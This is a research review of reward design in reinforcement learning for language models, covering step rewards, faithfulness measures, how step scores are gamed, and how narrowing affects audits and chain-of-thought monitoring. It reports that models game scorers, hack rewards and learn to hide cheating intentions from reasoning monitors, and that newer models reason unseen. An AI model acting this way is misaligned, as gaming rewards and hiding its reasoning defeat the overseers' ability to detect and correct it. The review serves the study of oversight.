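Some process rewards use only the answer checker that an outcome reward uses. For example, a step can be scored by how often continuations from it reach a correct answer, which assigns credit more precisely than an outcome reward does.

Rewarding each step by how often it leads to the right answer can keep one unlucky failure from making an approach less likely. Suppose a model can start a problem with algebra or a diagram, and each leads to the right answer half the time. If the only diagram attempt in a group fails, an outcome reward makes the diagram less likely. With accurate success rates, both openings have a value of 0.5, equal to the average, so neither becomes more or less likely. But if the model still uses diagrams badly, succeeding 20% of the time with them and 60% with algebra, both kinds of reward make the diagram less likely on average.

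Liu and colleagues tested this kind of credit on mathematics problems. Token entropy fell throughout training with GRPO, but fell and then rose with TreeRL and their own method, AttnRL. AttnRL starts its continuations from early steps that strongly influence later text, as measured by the model's attention weights. It also samples more from hard problems.

| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
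|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.7% | 66.0% |
| GRPO | 55.0% | 66.3% |
| TreeRL | 55.1% | 66.9% |
| AttnRL | 57.2% | 68.7% |

TreeRL was only slightly more accurate than GRPO, so more precise credit alone seems to have helped little. AttnRL's choice of where to branch and what to sample helped more. The rise in entropy is only weak evidence of more varied solutions, because token entropy also rose in ProRL's long training run while the model's final answers became more uniform.

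Training can also assign credit more precisely while rewarding only the final answer. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each token in an attempt with a blank and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. Influential tokens get a larger share of the attempt's advantage, and the total stays the same. A version that needs less compute estimates every token's influence in a single calculation.

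With this method, entropy did not collapse early. Qwen2.5-7B solved 33.9% of the 2025 AIME problems within 32 attempts, compared with 31.0% under GRPO, and 48.2% of the 2024 problems, compared with 45.0%. Each gain is only about one problem. However, the method beat GRPO in all six comparisons across two models and three competitions, and random weights gave no consistent gain. When a process reward improves coverage, some of the improvement may therefore come from assigning credit more accurately rather than from judging the steps.

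### Keeping reasoning close to the evidence

The strongest evidence for step rewards concerns how well a model's reasoning follows from the documents it is given. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) counts a step as faithful if the documents support or logically imply its claims. In the paper's human-labeled test set, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer.

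The study used GRPO to train three Qwen3 models, with and without a step scorer. The answer scores measure agreement with reference answers, and the faithfulness scores are averages of the judgments of individual steps.

| Model and reward | Answers, logic questions | Answers, fact questions | Faithfulness, Qwen judge | Faithfulness, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
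| 1.7B, answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| 1.7B, answer and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B, before training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| 4B, answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| 4B, answer and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
| 8B, before training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| 8B, answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| 8B, answer and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

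Rewarding only answers improved the smallest and largest models' answers but made these models less faithful, while the middle model became slightly more faithful. Adding the step reward improved both answers and faithfulness at every size, though the gain in faithfulness was large only for the smallest model.

The judges were not fully independent of the training. Qwen3.5-27B judged the results and had also helped label the step scorer's training data. The other judge, a Gemma model, came from the same family as another labeler. The trained models may therefore have learned to produce what these judges score highly, as well as how to reason faithfully.

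Gui and colleagues used FaithRL, which directly rewards supported steps, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that require combining facts from several documents. A verifier checked whether each step relied only on the evidence listed for the question. The share of supported steps in the model's training attempts rose from 51.4% to 82.5% with FaithRL, but did not improve meaningfully with GRPO. This increase is unsurprising because FaithRL rewards such steps during training. The result on GSM8K is more convincing because that dataset was not part of the training. In correct GSM8K solutions, 68.3% of FaithRL's steps were faithful to the reference solution, compared with 52.3% for GRPO.

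FaithRL also changes the outcome reward to encourage the model to refuse questions that the documents can't answer. A right answer or a proper refusal earns points equal to the model's initial rate of wrong answers, a wrong answer loses points equal to its initial rate of right answers, and an unnecessary refusal earns zero. Qwen initially answered 59.2% of the training dataset right and 16.3% wrong, so guessing would be worthwhile only above about 78% confidence. The table separates the effects of the two changes, averaging results over three sets of questions.

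| Training | Right answers and proper refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new outcome reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with step checks | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both changes | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the new outcome reward. Step checks alone reduced them less and lowered accuracy by five points, but combining the checks with the new reward recovered nearly all of that accuracy. The full method took only 13.7% more GPU time than GRPO. However, it requires a list of the evidence needed for each question, which most training data doesn't include.

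### How models can game step scores

A badly designed step reward encourages padding. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for each approved step. A sound six-step solution earns 1.6 points, but a wrong solution with 20 true but trivial steps earns 2. Averaging the step scores removes the direct reward for length, but padding still helps. A six-step solution with one bad step averages 0.83, and adding 14 harmless steps raises the average to 0.95. The faithfulness measures in GRACE and FaithRL are also averages over steps, so a model could raise them by restating the documents more often.

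Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, which removes the benefit of padding but favors short solutions. Six steps that each have a 95% probability of being correct give a score of 0.74, while 20 such steps give 0.36.

Trained scorers also make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns. The policy might learn to write steps that the scorer approves but that have little to do with how it reaches its answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step scorers bring back the opaque, exploitable judgments that RLVR had removed. It proposes using programs to check that each step's output has its declared type. These checks need no human labels, but checking only the type would let a wrong sum such as 92 + 63 = 145 pass, because 145 is a number.

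Scorers are weakest on material unlike their training data. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that process reward models typically fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, the problem sets they usually learn from. Process reward models also struggle with open-ended factual questions. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a standard process reward model found incorrect sentences in answers to search queries. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, was only 0.32 out of 1. Their improved scorer reached 0.34.

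Researchers have tried to make scorers harder to fool. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains one model to turn correct steps into convincing errors while the scorer learns to detect them. When this scorer guided other models' choice of steps on mathematics problems, their accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher than with the best competing scorer. The experiment did not use the scorer as a training reward, which would be a harder test because the policy would be learning to raise its score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. It rewards a verifier for correctly predicting whether a solution's final answer is right, and the verifier gets better at checking individual steps as a byproduct.

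### How approved steps can narrow a model

A step reward can reduce variety even if the model doesn't game it, because someone has to decide which steps count as good. Gui and colleagues assume that each question has a single chain of reasoning and a single minimal set of evidence. If two documents each establish a film director's nationality but only one is in that set, a step that uses the other counts as unsupported. So does a step that double-checks a fact against an extra source. This reward could therefore discourage a model from using helpful information it wasn't looking for.

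Step labels can also discourage changes of approach. Suppose a solver tries substitution, makes a mistake, notices it, and solves the problem by factoring. Uesato and colleagues would label every step from the mistake onwards as incorrect, including the recovery. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first mistake, so the recovery would get no credit from their labels either. Their annotators could also reject a true step as unreasonable, which might penalize valid but unusual methods. An outcome reward would reinforce the whole attempt, including the decision to switch methods.

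Rewarding agreement with documents can cause a similar problem when the documents are misleading. Ma, Shi and colleagues give the example of a document that says the novel *1984* came out in 1949. A model might conclude that George Orwell wrote it that year, but they note that he wrote it in 1948. They warn that rewards for faithfulness can make models rely too much on documents and too little on their own knowledge. Their scorer therefore checks separately whether each sentence agrees with the documents and whether it is true.

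The evidence so far doesn't show how large these effects are. The planning study counted distinct correct solutions, but its model was tiny and the reward was not the only thing that changed. Liu and colleagues measured token entropy, and the main results of GRACE and FaithRL cover accuracy and faithfulness. A direct test would train the same language model with and without step rewards, keeping the algorithm fixed, then compare coverage and the number of strategies among correct solutions.

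## What narrowing means for people who oversee models

Even a model trained with careful rewards needs checking. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides this work into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents. Narrowing affects all three, though most of these effects are inferred from measurements of the narrowing itself.

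### Rare behavior in a fixed number of tests

An auditor might run a model many times to see whether it ever does something harmful, such as deleting files without permission. If each run independently shows the behavior with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as pass@k. A 95% chance requires log 0.05 / log(1 − p) runs, or roughly 3/p.

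| How often the behavior occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 299 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

Sharpening can quickly make a behavior much rarer. If training squares the odds of a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs, the odds fall from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9,801, a rate of about 0.01%. An audit of 299 runs would almost certainly find the behavior before training and almost certainly miss it afterward.

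Users are better off if the behavior really has become a hundred times rarer. But a popular model might carry out ten million tasks, and a rate of 0.01% would still mean about 1,000 incidents.

A model can also keep a behavior that it no longer shows in tests. Zhou and Li's Countdown model could still finish solutions from openings that it had stopped using on its own. Harmful behavior might persist in the same way, though this is an inference from a number puzzle. Auditors could test for it by starting the model partway into the unwanted behavior and seeing whether the model continues.

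Auditors of a narrow model learn more from varying the prompts than from repeating them. Suppose a behavior always appears on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Running one randomly chosen prompt 299 times gives a 1% chance of seeing it, while running 299 different prompts once each gives a 95% chance. The same consistency would help investigators, who could reproduce an incident by rerunning the prompt that caused it.

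Narrowing makes a model's usual behavior easier to test. If a model does something in 70% of runs, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If it does so in 99% of runs, the standard error is about one point. Departures from this pattern should also be easier for a monitor to spot.

### Agreement, confidence and omissions

People often check an answer by asking a model the same question several times, so sharpening can mislead them by inflating the agreement between attempts. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions. The model answers easy questions correctly in 90% of attempts. On each hard question, it gives one answer in 60% of attempts and another in 40%, and the more frequent answer is right for half of these questions. When five attempts all agree, the answer is right 94% of the time.

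Training then makes the model always right on easy questions and sharpens the split on hard ones to 95–5. Accuracy on a single attempt rises from 70% to 75%, but unanimous answers are now right only 78% of the time. Hard questions now produce unanimous answers 77% of the time, up from 9%. Song, Kempe and Munos measured the loss of answer variety, and this effect on voting is an inference from it.

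When a model's confidence estimates are poor, reviewers who rely on them miss more errors. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers have time to check 200. If they picked at random, they would find about 20 of the errors. Checking the least confident answers first would have been no better for one of Damani and colleagues' RLVR models, whose stated confidence had a measured AUROC of 0.50. Their separate checking model achieved an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics, and at that level reviewers would find about 54 errors. That number is calculated from the measured AUROC, assuming that the scores follow normal curves.

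Written reasoning can also make a model more certain without making it more accurate. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning to reason about images. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning of one model, Video-R1, its accuracy on a set of visual questions barely changed (72.7% to 73.0%), but the entropy of its answer tokens rose from 0.15 to 4.13, meaning it was much less certain. Entropy rose in the other four models too. Someone using Video-R1's token probabilities to choose which answers to review would have seen much higher confidence with the reasoning, although accuracy was about the same.

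Reviewers who read only an agent's final report will miss any hazard the agent left out. Experiments have measured such omissions but have not shown that outcome rewards cause them.

### Whether answers depend on the written reasoning

A reviewer can learn more by reading the chain of thought, as long as the model relies on what it writes and writes enough for someone else to check. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions before and after RLVR.

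Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), shows how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. If the full reasoning has T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A model that is 95% sure of its answer before it starts reasoning, and stays 95% sure, scores zero. If the probability is 20% during the first half of the reasoning and 90% during the second, the score is 0.14 using natural logarithms.

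The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning is enough to reach the answer without the question. The team deletes the final answer and asks another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from the reasoning, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if both replies match and 0 otherwise. A high score doesn't mean that every step is present. A low score can also be unfair, because a solution that refers to "the given matrix" without copying it out would probably fail even if each step were right.

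Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, so RLVR neither generally worsened the reasoning nor reliably improved it. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

The model may not have needed to write out its reasoning on many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these copies were about five points more accurate on average than those that reasoned first. On the remaining tasks, the copies that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate. An outcome reward is the same whether the model does the work in its text or inside its network, so it doesn't encourage a model that can solve a task internally to write useful steps.

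The written steps also depended on how the model reasoned before training. Task scores that started low tended to end low. On a geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes and line equations that a reader could check. On a matrix task, it often wrote only a general plan, although its accuracy had improved.

Training the model on a few examples of good reasoning before RLVR greatly increased CIR and SR. The researchers chose eight tasks with scores near zero and first trained the model to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR was about 0.4 after RLVR, compared with 0.05 without examples, and SR was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy usually improved as well.

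Adding either CIR or SR to the outcome reward also improved the reasoning, without any examples. Rewarding one generally raised the other, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the improvement remained with a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question. The main experiments used a three-billion-parameter model, and most of the tasks were puzzles, so the results may not hold for large models on long tasks.

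### Why studies of faithfulness disagree

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) plants a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of a model's chain of thought, then lets the model continue. To count as faithful, the model must meet two conditions. First, its reasoning and answer must agree, both with and without the planted argument, unless it explains why it changed its mind. Second, the planted argument must change either the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

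Across 12 open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because the reasoning was inconsistent with the answer. Failures were most common in mathematics and code. Within model families, adding RLVR after supervised fine-tuning could lower faithfulness even when accuracy did not drop. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

This definition also counts some behavior that a reviewer would welcome as a failure. If a model points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, the planted argument counts as having no influence, because neither the model's conclusion nor its answer has changed. Training that encourages models to check their work could therefore lower the score. This is unlikely to explain most of the failures, since inconsistency was the main cause.

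Zhao and colleagues found a similar drift in models that process images. As reinforcement learning continued, accuracy rose but the reasoning increasingly supported a different answer from the one the model gave. Their measure checks only whether the reasoning and answer match, not whether the reasoning caused the answer.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their written steps. They delete one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and count how often the answer changes. The table shows this rate for some of their models, along with the paper's labels.

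| Model | Label in the paper | Answer changed, film reviews | Answer changed, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | RL-trained | 88% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | RL-trained | 40% | 91% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Not RL-trained | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 15% | 5% |
| Average of small models | Small | 8% | 55% |

The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it covers models from different companies rather than the same model before and after training. The labels are also doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty classify the reasoning version of xAI's Grok-4 as not trained with reinforcement learning because of how it behaves, which makes the argument circular. They call GPT-OSS general-purpose, while Han and colleagues treat it as a reasoning model. Their two DeepSeek-R1 models have 32 and 70 billion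 parameters, the same sizes as two models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, so those results may reflect imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

Ability is another confound. A strong model can solve school mathematics without writing anything down, so deleting a sentence of its reasoning does little harm. Weaker models need the steps, which would explain why the small models, however they were trained, depended on them far more than GPT-5.4 did.

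The results for o4-mini look suspicious for a different reason. A film review is either positive or negative, so blind guessing would match the original answer about half the time. But o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time when shown a single sentence of its reasoning, and shuffling the sentences changed its answer in 91% of cases. Results this far from chance suggest a fault in the test, such as counting replies with no usable answer as changed answers.

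Testing whether a model depends on its reasoning by deleting one sentence at a time also misses some real dependence. Kimi-K2.5 scored 2% on school mathematics when told to answer directly and 96% when it reasoned first, so it needed its reasoning, but deleting any one sentence changed the answer only about 1% of the time. If a model writes a calculation twice, a reader can delete either copy without affecting the answer.

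The comparisons by Yu's and Han's teams deserve more weight as evidence of what outcome rewards do, because they look at related models with different training. They show that dependence on written reasoning can fall while accuracy rises. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that this dependence rises when a task is hard enough that the model does much better by writing out its reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that RLVR can improve monitorability without any reward for it, which would fit the results on hard tasks.

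### The risk of rewarding what the reasoning says

If outcome rewards don't guarantee useful reasoning, developers could reward the reasoning directly, but a model may then learn to write reasoning that looks good while behaving just as badly. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalized a coding model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating.

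*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a similar result from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run where the reward could depend on the model's reasoning, signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before.

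These figures show how a monitor could detect fewer hacks even as the number of hacks rose. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80.

The harm may depend on what the reward measures. A penalty for admitting to cheating gives the model a direct reason to stop admitting it. Yu and colleagues reward reasoning only for affecting the answer and for being something another model can follow, so an honest account of cheating could still score well. However, a model could raise its CIR by acting unsure until late in its reasoning, even if it could have answered immediately.

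In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) also reward reasoning without judging its content. They reward its mutual information with the output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce. If a model is equally likely to approve or reject a request, reasoning that makes the decision certain provides one bit of information, and reasoning that fits both decisions equally well provides none.

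*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tested this training on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without such damage, the training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses. But the paper acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't become better at manipulating its reasoning. Leaving the monitor out of training only avoids giving the model a particular monitor to evade.

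Testing with monitors that weren't used in training helps catch reasoning that only looks better. In its reinforcement learning experiments, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses one model to judge reasoning during training and three others to evaluate the result. Reasoning that just suits the training judge should improve less when the other three judge it, although all four could miss the same flaws.

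Combining rewards can also cause problems. Zhao and colleagues restored agreement between models' reasoning and answers by rewarding it directly. Training on examples with misleading text had, on its own, made the models more robust. But when the researchers combined the two, training became unstable and the models sometimes settled on shortcuts.

### How monitoring is changing

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that several properties that support monitoring are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

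Newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written steps, including ones that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' did.

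Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, trace a model's ability to reason without writing largely to pretraining. This ability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text (that is, as its perplexity falls), and some changes to model architecture also increase it. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Outcome rewards don't require a model to show its work, but given these other causes, a developer could change every reward and still end up with a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

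Reinforcement learning may matter more for whether a model can control what its reasoning shows. OpenAI tested this in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) by asking models, for example, to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters in their reasoning. No frontier model tested complied more than 15.4% of the time, and OLMo-3-7B's compliance fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of RLVR on mathematics. Narrowing may help overseers here, because a model that can't adjust its reasoning on request may also struggle to disguise it.

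Wang, Low and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning can also increase this control, as can training on text written by other models. The two findings may not conflict. The OLMo-3 run rewarded only mathematical answers, so it gave the model no incentive to keep following instructions about its reasoning. Developers train frontier models on a much wider range of tasks, which may explain the difference, though this is untested. Both studies measure compliance with explicit instructions, which is only a proxy for what a model would do if it had an incentive to hide something.

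An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitorability has since declined with Astra, but this doesn't show that outcome rewards caused the decline.
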